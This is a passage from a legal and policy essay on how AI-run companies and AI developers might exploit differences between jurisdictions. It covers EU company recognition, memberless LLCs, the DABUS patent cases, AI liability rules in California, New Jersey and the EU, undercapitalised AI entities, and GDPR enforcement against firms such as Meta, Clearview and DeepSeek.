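European countries have traditionally differed over which law applies to foreign companies. Some apply the law of the place of incorporation, as American states do. Others have used the real-seat rule. *Corporate Chartering and Federalism* explains that this rule requires a company to get its charter in the state where it has its principal place of business. Under the rule's strict form, a company run from Munich with a foreign charter is not valid, and its owners may be personally liable for its debts.

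The EU's treaties give companies freedom of establishment, and the Court of Justice has used it to stop member states from applying the real-seat rule to one another's companies.

- In *Centros* (1999), a Danish couple formed a company in Britain but planned to trade only in Denmark. This avoided Denmark's minimum capital of 200,000 kroner. Denmark refused to register a branch, and the court held that it had to. Choosing the member state with the least restrictive company law was not in itself an abuse.
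- In *Überseering* (2002), a Dutch company sued a German builder over defective work. German courts held that the company could not sue, because its real seat had moved to Germany when two Germans bought its shares. The Court of Justice held that Germany had to respect the legal capacity the company had under Dutch law.
- In *Inspire Art* (2003), the Netherlands accepted that an English company existed, but required it to meet Dutch minimum capital rules because it traded only there. Directors would have been personally liable if it did not. The court rejected these rules too.

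Of the three cases, *Inspire Art* is closest to Ohio's proposal, since the Netherlands recognised the company but tried to impose its own rules on it. A member state can restrict a company from another member state only if the restriction serves an important public interest, does not discriminate, and goes no further than necessary. The chartering state has more freedom to restrict its own companies. In *Daily Mail* (1988), the court let Britain require a British company to get consent before it moved its central management abroad.

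Burri (2018), in *Free Movement of Algorithms*, concludes that member states would have to recognise one another's companies even if an AI system controlled them. If no human had any control, criminal law might have nobody to punish, so member states could adopt targeted measures, such as requiring the company to name a responsible person in a register or on its letterhead. But refusing to recognise the company would go too far, because it would not help to enforce the law. The cases support this conclusion well, but the companies in them had human directors, and a court might give a member state more latitude if no human was in charge.

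Once a member state agreed to charter an AI-run company, the company might therefore be recognised across the EU more easily than a similar company would be across the United States. An American state can depart from the internal affairs rule by statute, but a member state can't override the EU treaties with its own laws. The other member states' best response might be an EU law setting common rules for such companies.

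Freedom of establishment covers only companies formed under a member state's law and based in the EU. In 2008 Germany's highest civil court applied the real-seat rule to a Swiss company run from Germany and treated it as a German partnership. A Marshall Islands company run from Germany would face the same risk. A Delaware company is better protected, because a 1954 treaty between Germany and the United States requires each to recognise the other's companies. An AIC would probably qualify, since the treaty defines companies broadly.

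### Whether software can already control a company

Recognising AICs is less of a change than it appears if software can already control an ordinary company. In Shawn Bayern's method, an LLC's only member withdraws and leaves software in control, which works only if the LLC can last without members. Under the uniform act on which more than twenty states base their LLC laws, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. But Bayern (2019) points out in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that the operating agreement can change this default. New York allows 180 days or another period set by the agreement.

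Scherer (2018) objects in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* that New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of one or more persons, so a company with no members is no longer an LLC. Scherer also argues that courts would refuse to read the statutes in a way that leads to such an absurd result. Bayern (2019) replies in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* that definitions don't override a statute's operative rules, and that Virginia expressly lets people form an LLC before it has any members.

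Bayern also asks who would bring the case. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbours learn that a robot controls the company only after the house has risen in value to $390,000. The seller has already been paid, and the neighbours have suffered no obvious legal wrong. It would be odd to return the house to the seller and let them keep the money too.

Bayern's reply on definitions is convincing for an LLC that is between members. It is weaker for one that will never have members again, because a court could read the 90 or 180 days as time to find a new member. But Bayern also has methods that don't need a company without members. Two LLCs can become each other's only member. Or a founder can recruit 1,000 members who barely know one another, require 990 of them to approve any change, and pay 20 of them to always vote no. The members then can't interfere with the software.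 A court would find this hard to forbid without threatening ordinary voting agreements.

German lawyers have argued since 1915 about limited companies that lose their last member. Bayern, Burri and colleagues report in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* that, under the prevailing view, such a company can exist only for a transitional period before it dissolves. One objection to letting it continue is that it has nobody to make its decisions. The paper suggests that this objection is much weaker if an autonomous system can make them.

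Bayern argues that only one state has to permit such a company, because the others will follow the internal affairs rule. That is probably true of states with no strong policy on the matter, but less certain for a state that has banned AI managers, since its legislature can override the rule.

Still, a state can refuse to recognise an AI-run company only if it knows that an AI runs it. Operating agreements are usually private, and LoPucki warns that governments can't tell which companies they charter have non-human controllers. An AIC, however, must put "AIC" or the full phrase in its name, and its public certificate must state that an AI agent manages it. Other states could therefore reject the supervised Delaware company more easily than an ordinary LLC that software secretly controls. If enough states did, owners would have a reason to prefer the secretly controlled LLC.

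### DABUS: a status that did not spread

Patent law offers a test of whether a new legal status for AI spreads from one country to others. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, filed patent applications in many countries for a food container and a flashing emergency light. The applications named DABUS, an AI system he had built, as the inventor, but claimed ownership for Thaler.

| Jurisdiction | Result |
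|---|---|
| South Africa | Granted a patent naming DABUS in July 2021 |
| Australia | A judge accepted DABUS as inventor in July 2021, but an appeal court reversed this in April 2022 |
| European Patent Office | Its appeal board refused in December 2021 |
| United States | A federal appeals court refused in August 2022 |
| United Kingdom | The Supreme Court refused in December 2023 |
| Germany | The Federal Court of Justice required a human inventor in June 2024, but let Thaler fill that role |

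South Africa's grant was weak evidence that an AI system can be an inventor. The country's patent office checks that an application is formally complete but does not examine whether the invention is new. It also published no reasoned decision about DABUS, so judges elsewhere had no argument to follow.

Even a well-reasoned grant would not have bound other countries. A South African patent gives its owner rights only in South Africa, and under the Paris Convention, the main treaty on patents, a patent in one country is independent of patents on the same invention elsewhere. Thaler could use the first filing date in later applications, but he had to satisfy each country's law on inventors separately, and most of those laws require a human inventor.

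Once Delaware has chartered a company, other states treat it as a company unless they have a reason not to. An AI-run company can therefore expand into other states by default, without the new approval that Thaler needed in every country.

An AI system that was itself a legal person would probably be treated more like DABUS. The internal affairs rule would not help it, because it would not be a company, and Idaho and Utah have already refused legal personhood to AI systems. States have not always recognised even an established personal status granted elsewhere. Many refused to recognise same-sex marriages from elsewhere until the Supreme Court required every state to do so in 2015, and the Full Faith and Credit Clause did not prevent this.

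In Germany, Thaler could continue with a patent application that named him as the inventor and added that he had prompted DABUS to create the invention. An AIC's owner who named a human manager to satisfy a ban like Ohio's would make a similar compromise.

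## Who pays for harm done by AI, and under which country's law

A state that recognises an AI-run company gives injured people a defendant to sue, but the company may not have enough money to pay them. California, New Jersey and the EU are taking different approaches to liability for AI. A firm can't escape most of these rules by registering elsewhere, because courts usually choose which law applies based on where the victim lives or where the injury happened. But it can limit how much victims collect by keeping very little money in the company that causes the harm.

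### Blaming the AI

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking a full-fare flight. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$812.

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, reports no known case in which such a defence had succeeded, so the law is mainly a precaution.

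Two industry groups feared that courts would read the bill as excluding all evidence about the AI system. Senators amended it in September 2025 to clarify which evidence defendants may still present, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025). The final text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, allows evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of "any other person or entity".

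That last phrase could matter for AI-run companies. Suppose Air Canada had hired a separate AI-run company to answer passengers in California. It could then blame a legal entity instead of software, and AB 316 would not prevent that argument. It might still lose, because businesses are usually liable for what others say on their behalf. But in California a defendant generally pays only its own share of non-economic losses such as pain. If a jury put most of the fault on an AI-run company with no money, the victim would not receive that company's share of the non-economic damages.

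AB 316 also does not affect limited liability, because the owner of a Delaware AIC can rely on limited liability without claiming that the AI acted on its own.

Claimants in California must still prove their case, which often means showing that someone was careless. A New Jersey bill, A5607, would remove the need to show carelessness in chatbot cases by classing chatbots as consumer products. A provider could then be liable for a user's injury even if it had taken all reasonable care (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). The bill covers businesses that develop or distribute chatbots, and was in the Assembly's appropriations committee in mid-November 2026. Another New Jersey bill, A5090, would fine generative AI platforms $20,000 per violation for failing to prevent certain harmful conduct but, unlike A5607, would excuse those that had made reasonable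 efforts.

### Software as a product in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, expressly defines software as a product. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

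Proving a defect in an AI model is hard for an outsider, so the directive lets a court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claim is plausible. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume a defect. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect, a causal link or both, the court must also presume whichever of these the claimant shows is likely. The defendant can rebut these presumptions.

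The directive applies to products first marketed or put into service in the EU after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, but the EU corrected it in May. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new one. A developer that rushed out a model by 8 December would therefore gain little if it later changed the model substantially.

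Member states must write the directive into national law, and many are late. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany published its law on 27 October, but Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Until a country passes its own law, an injured person there generally can't rely on the directive against a private firm, although courts must read existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

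The directive has large gaps even where it applies. Only human beings can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used solely for professional purposes, and the loss of private data. An AI agent that makes bad trades with a customer's savings causes none of these. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes, and that the directive would not change this.

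A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, might have filled some of the gaps. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault caused what the AI system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so these claims still fall under the separate fault rules of the 27 member states.

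### Finding a defendant within reach

A German judgment against a manufacturer in the Marshall Islands is worth little if the manufacturer has no assets in Europe. The Product Liability Directive therefore lets the victim claim from others in the supply chain:

1. The importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU are liable alongside a foreign manufacturer.
2. If the EU has neither, a fulfilment service provider is liable. This is a firm that does at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching.
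3. If the victim can't identify any of these in the EU, a distributor is liable unless it names one of them, or its own supplier, within a month of a request.
4. An online marketplace is liable on the same terms if it led consumers to believe that it was itself the seller or controlled the seller.

The chain works well for a robot shipped to Europe but less well for a chatbot that Europeans use through a foreign company's website, because nobody warehouses or dispatches a chatbot and it may have no separate importer or distributor. The authorised representative may then be the only defendant in Europe. The AI Act requires many foreign providers to appoint one, and such a representative seems to fit the directive's definition, which covers anyone in the EU with a manufacturer's written mandate for specified tasks. A sensible representative would ask the provider for insurance or a deposit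 before accepting the job.

The directive is stronger when foreign AI reaches Europeans through European businesses, as much of it does. A French company that sells an American AI agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer. So does a company that substantially modifies a model without the original developer's consent and then markets it. If a company builds a defective model into its product, both the company and the model's developer are liable, and the victim can claim full compensation from either.

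Free and open-source software is exempt only if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. A company that gives away a model to attract customers for its paid services may not qualify, because the directive's definition of marketing includes products supplied free of charge.

### Which law a European court applies

*Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2007), known as Rome II, determines which country's law governs most cross-border injuries in the EU. Generally, the law of the country where the damage occurs applies, wherever the event that caused it took place. If both sides live in the same country, that country's law applies instead.

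Products have their own rule, in *Chapter II Torts/Delicts*. The court first tries the law of the country where the victim lives, then of the country where the victim got the product, and then of the country where the damage occurred. It uses the first of these countries in which the product was on sale. (France, Spain and several other member states use an older Hague convention instead.)

Suppose an AI-run company from the Marshall Islands sells a medication app in Germany and Austria. A woman who lives in Munich takes a dangerous dose on the app's advice while on holiday in Vienna. German law governs her claim, so she benefits from Germany's new statute. If her Austrian friend made the same mistake, Austrian law would govern, and the friend might have to wait for Austria's parliament to pass a similar one. The company's place of registration doesn't matter in either case.

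If the company could not reasonably have foreseen that anyone would market the app, or one like it, in Germany, the law of the company's own habitual residence would apply instead. Under *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007*, a company's habitual residence is its place of central administration, not its place of registration. For an ordinary company, that is where its senior managers work. If an AI agent makes all the decisions, a court might look to the owner's address or to the location of the servers, which the company can easily move. But a company that sells through a worldwide app store will rarely be able to say that it could not have foreseen sales in Germany.

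### When an American court can hear the case

American states have no common statute like Rome II. Most apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the injury, which is usually the state where it happened. Some still apply the law of the place of injury as a fixed rule. California applies the law of the state whose policy would suffer more if ignored. Under any of these methods, a Californian injured in California by an out-of-state AI system could probably rely on AB 316 in a California court.

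The court also needs jurisdiction over the defendant, which depends partly on where the company is registered. After *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014), a state's courts can hear any claim against a company, wherever the events happened, only if the company is "at home" there, which normally means that it is incorporated or has its principal place of business in that state. Anyone injured by a Delaware AIC can therefore sue it in Delaware, but a Marshall Islands company may not be at home in any American state.

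Elsewhere, the claim must arise from or relate to the company's own dealings with the state. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a New Jersey worker lost four fingers in a metal-cutting machine made by an English company. The company sold its machines in the United States through an independent distributor in Ohio, and at most four had reached New Jersey. The Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts had no jurisdiction over the company. But in *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), it let courts in two states hear claims about cars first sold elsewhere, because Ford had advertised, sold and repaired the same models in those two states for years.

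A foreign company that sells chatbot subscriptions directly to people in New Jersey more closely resembles Ford. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), a federal appeals court let a Californian sue a Canadian e-commerce company in California for allegedly taking data from his phone. A laboratory that only publishes model weights, and never deals with New Jersey, more closely resembles the English manufacturer. The reach of New Jersey's bill therefore matters, because the victim could instead sue a local business that distributes the foreign chatbot.

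Claimants also choose courts for their favourable law. After a plane crash in Scotland in 1976, the representative of several Scottish victims sued the American manufacturers in the United States, and admitted doing so because American law was more favourable. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld the trial court's decision to dismiss the case so that it could be heard in Scotland. Defendants have the opposite incentive and often ask for such dismissals.

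In the EU, an injured person can often choose between the courts where a European defendant is based, where it made the product and where the harm occurred. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) predicts that differences between national versions of the directive will encourage this. How much a claimant gains depends on which rules differ. Finland does not let a manufacturer escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, while Germany mostly does. This defence is valuable to AI developers, who are often surprised by flaws in their own models. But under Rome II, the law governing the claim determines whether the defence is available, so a claimant from Munich could not avoid it by suing in Helsinki. Rules on disclosing documents depend more on which court hears the case, so they are a better reason to choose one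 country's courts over another's.

### Twenty companies running one model

Choice-of-law rules can't get victims full compensation if the liable company has too little money. Suppose twenty AI-run companies hold 0.5m each, and one of them causes 10m of harm. It pays 0.5m and fails, and its victims lose the other 9.5m. A single firm running the same business with the companies' combined capital of 10m would have paid in full.

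The split also gives each company less reason to be careful. Suppose a safety test costs 50,000 and would cut the chance of the 10m harm from 2% to 1%. The test is worth doing because it prevents 100,000 of expected harm. The single firm would run it to protect its own money. One of the twenty companies would skip it, because it would save only 5,000 (1% of 0.5m).

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank analysed this problem in a November 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can easily divide a business among many of them. A minimum capital rule that applies to each entity separately, as Delaware's would, protects victims poorly in that case, because each victim can recover only from one entity's assets.

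Zucca also argues that many entities may run on the same model. If the model has a defect, all twenty companies could cause 10m of harm each in the same week. The total would be 200m, and even the single firm, with its 10m of capital, could pay only a twentieth of that.

In that case the model's developer is the one who could have prevented the harm. Zucca compares the developer to a bank that makes loans, bundles them and sells them to investors. The bank has less reason to check borrowers once someone else bears the losses, so regulators make it keep at least 5% of the risk. The AI developer passes its risk to the companies that deploy the model and, once they run out of money, to victims who never agreed to a price for it. In the example, deployers would leave 190m unpaid. A 5% share of that is only 9.5m, but Zucca finds that the developer would need to bear nearly all of the 190m to take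 efficient care. If nobody can observe its safety work, it would have to bear the full 200m.

EU insurance rules set capital requirements to give an insurer a 99.5% chance of surviving the coming year. Under that standard, a developer whose only risk was a 0.4% annual chance of the shared defect appearing would pass with no capital at all, because it would have a 99.6% chance of surviving the year. Reducing the chance of the defect to 0.1% would prevent 0.6m of expected harm a year, but the developer's capital requirement would stay at zero.

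Arbel (2026) and co-authors are more hopeful about companies run by AI. They propose "A-corps", which humans would own and AI systems would run. The AI systems would need the company's property to pursue their goals, so they would share control only with systems that have the same goals. The company would then respond to the threat of liability much as a rational person would. This would solve the problem of working out which of many copies of a program to hold responsible. But an A-corp can lose only what it owns, so if it holds 0.5m, a 10m claim deters it no more than a 0.5m claim.

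### Making someone pay

Zucca would pool liability across entities under common control, make developers liable for defects in their models, and require them to hold capital to cover that liability. Compulsory insurance is another option. These remedies differ most when a model shared by several entities fails.

| Arrangement | One company causes 10m of harm | A shared defect causes 200m of harm |
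|---|---|---|
| Twenty separate companies with 0.5m each | Victims receive 0.5m | Victims receive 10m |
| The same companies with pooled liability | 10m | 10m |
| The developer is also liable | 10m, if the model was defective | 200m, if the developer has it |
| Each company carries 10m of insurance | 10m | 200m, if the insurers have it |

*Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi case, tested the pooling of liability among related companies. A cab hit a pedestrian. It belonged to a fleet that William Carlton had allegedly divided among ten companies, each with two cabs and the legal minimum of $10,000 in insurance per cab. New York's highest court refused to make Carlton pay personally just because the companies had so little. It suggested that the companies might be liable for one another if they operated as one business, and said that raising the insurance minimum was a job for the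 legislature.

A statute could go further and make pooling automatic for companies with the same owner. It should probably protect only strangers like that pedestrian, not lenders. Finding out who controls each company would be difficult, because an owner could register each one in a friend's name or use an offshore registry that keeps owners secret. According to Markovic, Hoel and Aguirre want a national registry that links every AI agent to a human supervisor. This would help if people registered honestly. Pooling also wouldn't apply to twenty unrelated owners who use the same model.

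**Developer liability** can reach all of them through one defendant, and the developer can fix the defect once for everybody. Hoel and Aguirre favour more liability for developers who build agents whose reasoning people can't read. The EU's directive already makes the developer of a defective component liable. However, it doesn't require the developer to hold any capital, and in countries such as Germany the developer can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect.

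The obvious objection is that developers would pay for harm caused by their customers' recklessness. Limiting liability to defects would largely answer this, but courts would have to decide whether a model was defective or a company used it badly. Developer liability would also do little against a small foreign laboratory that publishes its model's weights and has no assets in Europe.

Compulsory insurance is the best remedy when companies relocate, because a host state can demand proof of cover before a company may serve its market, as countries do with foreign cars. It can also restore the incentive to be careful. An insurer covering a 2% annual chance of 10m in harm must charge at least 200,000 a year. If the safety test halves the risk, the premium could fall by 100,000, which is more than the test costs. This incentive works only if the insurer can check that the company ran the test.

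A shared defect would be much harder to insure. If twenty companies each pay 200,000 a year, premiums total 4m a year, and a 200m loss would use up fifty years of them. Insurers would want to exclude or cap such losses, so a legislature that required cover would still need developers or a common fund to pay for what insurance did not. The Product Liability Directive allows, but does not require, member states to use or create compensation schemes for victims of insolvent defendants, preferably without public money.

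## Data protection: firms that choose their regulator or stay out of reach

Most AI laws are too new for anyone to know how firms will respond to them, but privacy law has a longer record. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018. It covers many of the companies that now develop AI and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide annual revenue. Some firms responded by moving users' contracts to another company in the same group. Others have benefited from having a particular national regulator, or have stayed outside the EU and ignored GDPR fines.

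The GDPR applies when a company uses personal data in connection with an establishment in the EU, wherever the people concerned live. It also applies to a company with no EU establishment if it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. A firm can avoid the first rule by reorganising itself, but not the second, which depends on where the people are.

### Facebook's change of contract

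Until 2018, Facebook users outside the United States and Canada had a contract with the company's Irish subsidiary, so someone in Lagos or São Paulo would have had rights under the GDPR. In April 2018, Facebook confirmed a change of terms that moved about 1.5 billion of these users to its US company and left only Europeans with the Irish one, according to Reuters' *Facebook to put 1.5 billion users out of reach* (2018). Pollman cites this change as arbitrage. LinkedIn made a similar change.

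The change had no tax implications for Facebook, which was still trying to recruit more than 100 people in Ireland. Michael Veale, a technology policy researcher, told Reuters that the affected users would no longer be able to complain to the Irish regulator or sue in Irish courts. They would depend on US law, which gave less protection to data such as browsing history.

Facebook replied that it applied the same privacy protections everywhere and had changed the contracts because EU law requires privacy notices to use legal terms that don't exist in US law. Even if that was the reason, the users now had a company policy, which Facebook could change, in place of legal rights. The maximum fine stayed the same because the GDPR bases it on worldwide revenue, but far fewer people could bring a claim.

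This worked because many of the users lived in countries with no comparable law. Brazil passed one in August 2018, and it protects people in Brazil whichever Facebook company they have a contract with. After Britain left the EU, Facebook moved its British users to the US company as well. These users kept most of their protection because Britain had copied the GDPR into its law, including the rule on foreign firms. An AI company could make the same change for its customers abroad, but those customers would lose protection only if they had been relying on the law of the provider's home state.

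### One lead regulator for each firm

Facebook could not remove its European users from the GDPR, but a firm with offices in the EU can influence which country's regulator supervises it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the data protection authority in the country of the firm's main EU establishment leads on cross-border cases. The main establishment is normally the firm's central administration in the EU, or another EU office if that office decides how the firm uses personal data, and a postal address alone should not qualify.

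Google, Meta, TikTok, LinkedIn and X have their main EU establishment in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads their GDPR cases. Facebook set up its Irish company in 2008, ten years before the GDPR applied, and took advantage of Ireland's low corporate tax. Tax probably explains the choice better than privacy enforcement, although a slow or lenient regulator would give a firm another reason to stay.

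The lead authority can't simply do as it likes. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), a cross-border case goes through these steps:

1. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned.
2. They give their views, which can include a "relevant and reasoned objection".
3. The lead authority either amends the draft or refers the objection to the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities.
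4. The Board settles the dispute, and the lead authority must follow its ruling in the final decision.

A firm with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so every national authority can act against it separately. OpenAI was in this position in March 2023, when Italy's authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI then took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about a month. In 2024 OpenAI made Ireland its main establishment, and the Italian authority passed the continuing issues to Ireland's authority. OpenAI may have had other reasons for choosing Ireland, but the move gave it one lead authority instead of many possible regulators.

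### Whether Ireland is lenient

Ireland has imposed eight of the ten largest GDPR fines, and its fines total almost four times those of France, which ranks second, according to a survey by the law firm DLA Piper reported by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. The size of these fines is evidence against the claim by Lancieri and colleagues that technology companies have "successfully captured" the Irish regulator to prevent enforcement of the GDPR.

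The total reached €4.04 billion by April 2026. In September the Data Protection Commission (2026) fined Google another €403 million over its use of location data. The European Data Protection Board's *Irish Data Protection Commission fines MTCH EUR 11 million* reports a smaller fine in November on the company behind Tinder. The two fines bring the total to about €4.45 billion.

These figures make Ireland look stricter than it was, partly because it supervises most of the largest firms and imposed some of its biggest fines only after other countries objected. Ireland had proposed fining WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million for failing to explain how it used people's data. The Board told Ireland to reconsider, and the fine in 2021 was €225 million. In a case about Meta's transfers of data to the United States, Ireland had proposed no fine. The Board ordered one, and in 2023 Ireland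 fined Meta €1.2 billion, the largest GDPR fine on record. The Board's intervention in these two cases added about €1.4 billion, roughly a third of all the fines Ireland had imposed by April 2026.

A lead authority could also protect a firm by investigating too little. In cases about advertising on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, the Board told the Irish authority to open new investigations into sensitive data. The Irish authority sued, arguing that the Board had exceeded its powers, and lost in January 2025. The EU's General Court held that other authorities may object to the scope of an investigation and that the Board can order the lead authority to widen it.

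The Board made no binding decisions in 2024 or 2025. McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report* says the Board interprets this as progress in building consensus. Ireland may now be writing drafts that it expects the other authorities to accept, in which case the threat of being overruled has worked. But the other authorities may also have become less willing to contest Ireland's drafts, and the number of disputes is consistent with either explanation.

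The stronger criticism of Ireland is that it is slow. It took more than six and a half years to decide the Google inquiry, which it opened in February 2020, and even longer to decide the Tinder inquiry. At the end of 2025 it had 87 statutory inquiries open, 53 of them cross-border. It can act faster when it goes to court. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court to stop X from training its Grok AI models on Europeans' posts, and X agreed within days to suspend doing so. But at the end of 2025 Ireland was still gathering information for a full inquiry into Grok's training, which it had begun that April.

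Ireland has also collected very little of the money it is owed in fines. Its Data Protection Commission puts the total collected at about €20 million, including €17 million from a single fine on Meta. Every fine larger than that one was under appeal in April 2026. In 2025 Ireland collected €125,000, all of it from a public education body in Dublin. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) found that the amount paid had barely changed by September.

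The regulator says it has no choice. Under Irish law, a fine is not payable until a court confirms it, and the regulator can't collect it during an appeal. This is a fair defence, but it doesn't make Ireland less attractive to firms. If a firm expects to pay a €100 million fine in eight years, the fine costs it about €54 million in today's money, assuming a discount rate of 8% and no added interest. Eight years is realistic, because the WhatsApp inquiry began in December 2018 and the fine was still under appeal in April 2026.

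A court can also suspend orders to change how a firm operates. In April 2025 Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million and told it to stop sending Europeans' data to China unless it complied with the GDPR within six months. TikTok argued that the orders would force it to relocate thousands of staff and spend billions of dollars. In November the High Court suspended the orders until the appeal, on condition that TikTok told its European users more about the transfers. In December the Supreme Court agreed to hear the regulator's challenge to the suspension.

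An EU regulation adopted in November 2025 is meant to speed up cross-border cases. From April 2027, lead authorities will have 15 months to complete most cross-border investigations, and up to 12 months more for complex ones. They will also have to tell other authorities about the main issues earlier, so that disputes over an investigation's scope come up before it is nearly finished. Even the longer limit is about a third of the time Ireland spent on Google. But the deadlines don't cover appeals in national courts, so firms may still wait years before they have to pay.

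### Clearview and the limits of a fine

Clearview AI is an American company that collects photographs of faces from the internet. A police force or security agency uploads a picture of someone, and Clearview's system searches for similar faces. The company says it has collected more than 60 billion images.

Clearview has no establishment in the EU, so national authorities acted separately. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. France added €5.2 million for failure to comply with its first decision. Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) puts the total at nearly €100 million. Clearview does not appear to have paid any of it. According to PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail*, the company ignored the fines and continued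 to operate.

Clearview can do this because it needs Europeans' photographs but not European customers. Sweden had already fined its police in 2021 for using the service unlawfully. Fines on users help keep Clearview out of the European market, but they also leave it with no sales there for a regulator to threaten. American courts traditionally refuse to enforce foreign penalties. Clearview has been more responsive in the United States, where in 2022 it settled a case under Illinois's biometric privacy law by agreeing not to sell access to its database to most private companies in the country.

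The UK's Information Commissioner fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice. Clearview appealed, and a tribunal ruled in 2023 that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction because Clearview served foreign governments. The Upper Tribunal reversed this decision in October 2025, and its *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) summarises the ruling.

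The case depends partly on what counts as monitoring someone's behaviour, which Clearview denies doing. The Upper Tribunal held that monitoring can include automatically collecting and sorting data for possible later use, even if no human is watching. It also held that the law covers a company whose processing relates to monitoring by someone else, such as a police force that uses its database, and that serving foreign governments does not exempt a private company. The ruling matters for AI because many systems collect or classify data about people long before a customer uses the results.

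Clearview appealed, and the Court of Appeal heard the case in October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the three grounds:

- whether Clearview itself monitors people in the UK;
- whether its processing relates to monitoring by its clients;
- whether work for foreign state clients is exempt.

Privacy International, a campaign group that supports the Commissioner, argues that the appeal must fail if Clearview itself monitors people, because Clearview doesn't claim an exemption for its own monitoring. Clearview says that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). No judgment had appeared by early December. If Clearview loses, the case goes back to the first tribunal, which must still decide whether the fine was justified. If the tribunal upholds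 the fine, the Commissioner would still have to find a way to collect it.

In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers in Austria, where some GDPR violations are crimes. A company can ignore a fine in a country where it has no assets, but its managers may be less willing to ignore a possible prison sentence, especially if they want to travel to Europe. Prosecutors may not bring charges, though, and the approach would be less useful against an AI-run company with no human managers.

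### DeepSeek and the app stores

Italy had more success against DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose chatbot became popular around the world in January 2025. Italy's data protection authority asked the companies behind the chatbot what personal data they collected and where they stored it. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the authority ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

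DeepSeek's argument was much weaker than Clearview's, because DeepSeek offered a service to people in Italy. It also depended on app stores run by companies with large businesses in Europe. Losing those stores made it harder for DeepSeek to reach new Italian users, and Italy did not have to collect any money in China. But people who had already installed the app could often still use it, and anyone could download the weights of DeepSeek's open models and run them without the company.

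DeepSeek later cooperated with a different Italian regulator, the competition authority, which had investigated whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its chatbot can make things up. The authority closed the case around the start of 2026, after the company made binding commitments to improve the warnings. DeepSeek was apparently less inclined to stay outside the law once it wanted to keep its Italian users and the remedy was easy.

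Clearview and DeepSeek both denied that European privacy law applied to them, but they stayed out of reach for different reasons. An AI developer that sells to Europeans is more like DeepSeek, while one that only uses Europeans' data and sells the resulting model elsewhere is more like Clearview. European states have little to bargain with in the second case, because the developer has no sales there to lose.

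### Apps that disappeared

Famous cases reveal little about small firms. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied small firms in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps halved after it took effect. Using a model of demand and entry, they estimated that consumers lost about a third of the long-run benefit they would otherwise have got from apps.

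The study mainly compares the store before and after the GDPR. It has no clean comparison group, since the law applies to developers anywhere who offer apps to Europeans, so other changes to the store at the time could explain part of the fall. Some of the apps may also have disappeared because they misused data, which the law was meant to prevent. A measure of consumer benefit based on how much people use apps would not fully count the gain in privacy.

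The study measures exit and entry but not how many developers relocated. If AI rules have similar effects, the main harm from strict rules may be the loss of products that small firms withdraw or never launch, which would not show up in a count of firms moving abroad.

### What the AI Act changed

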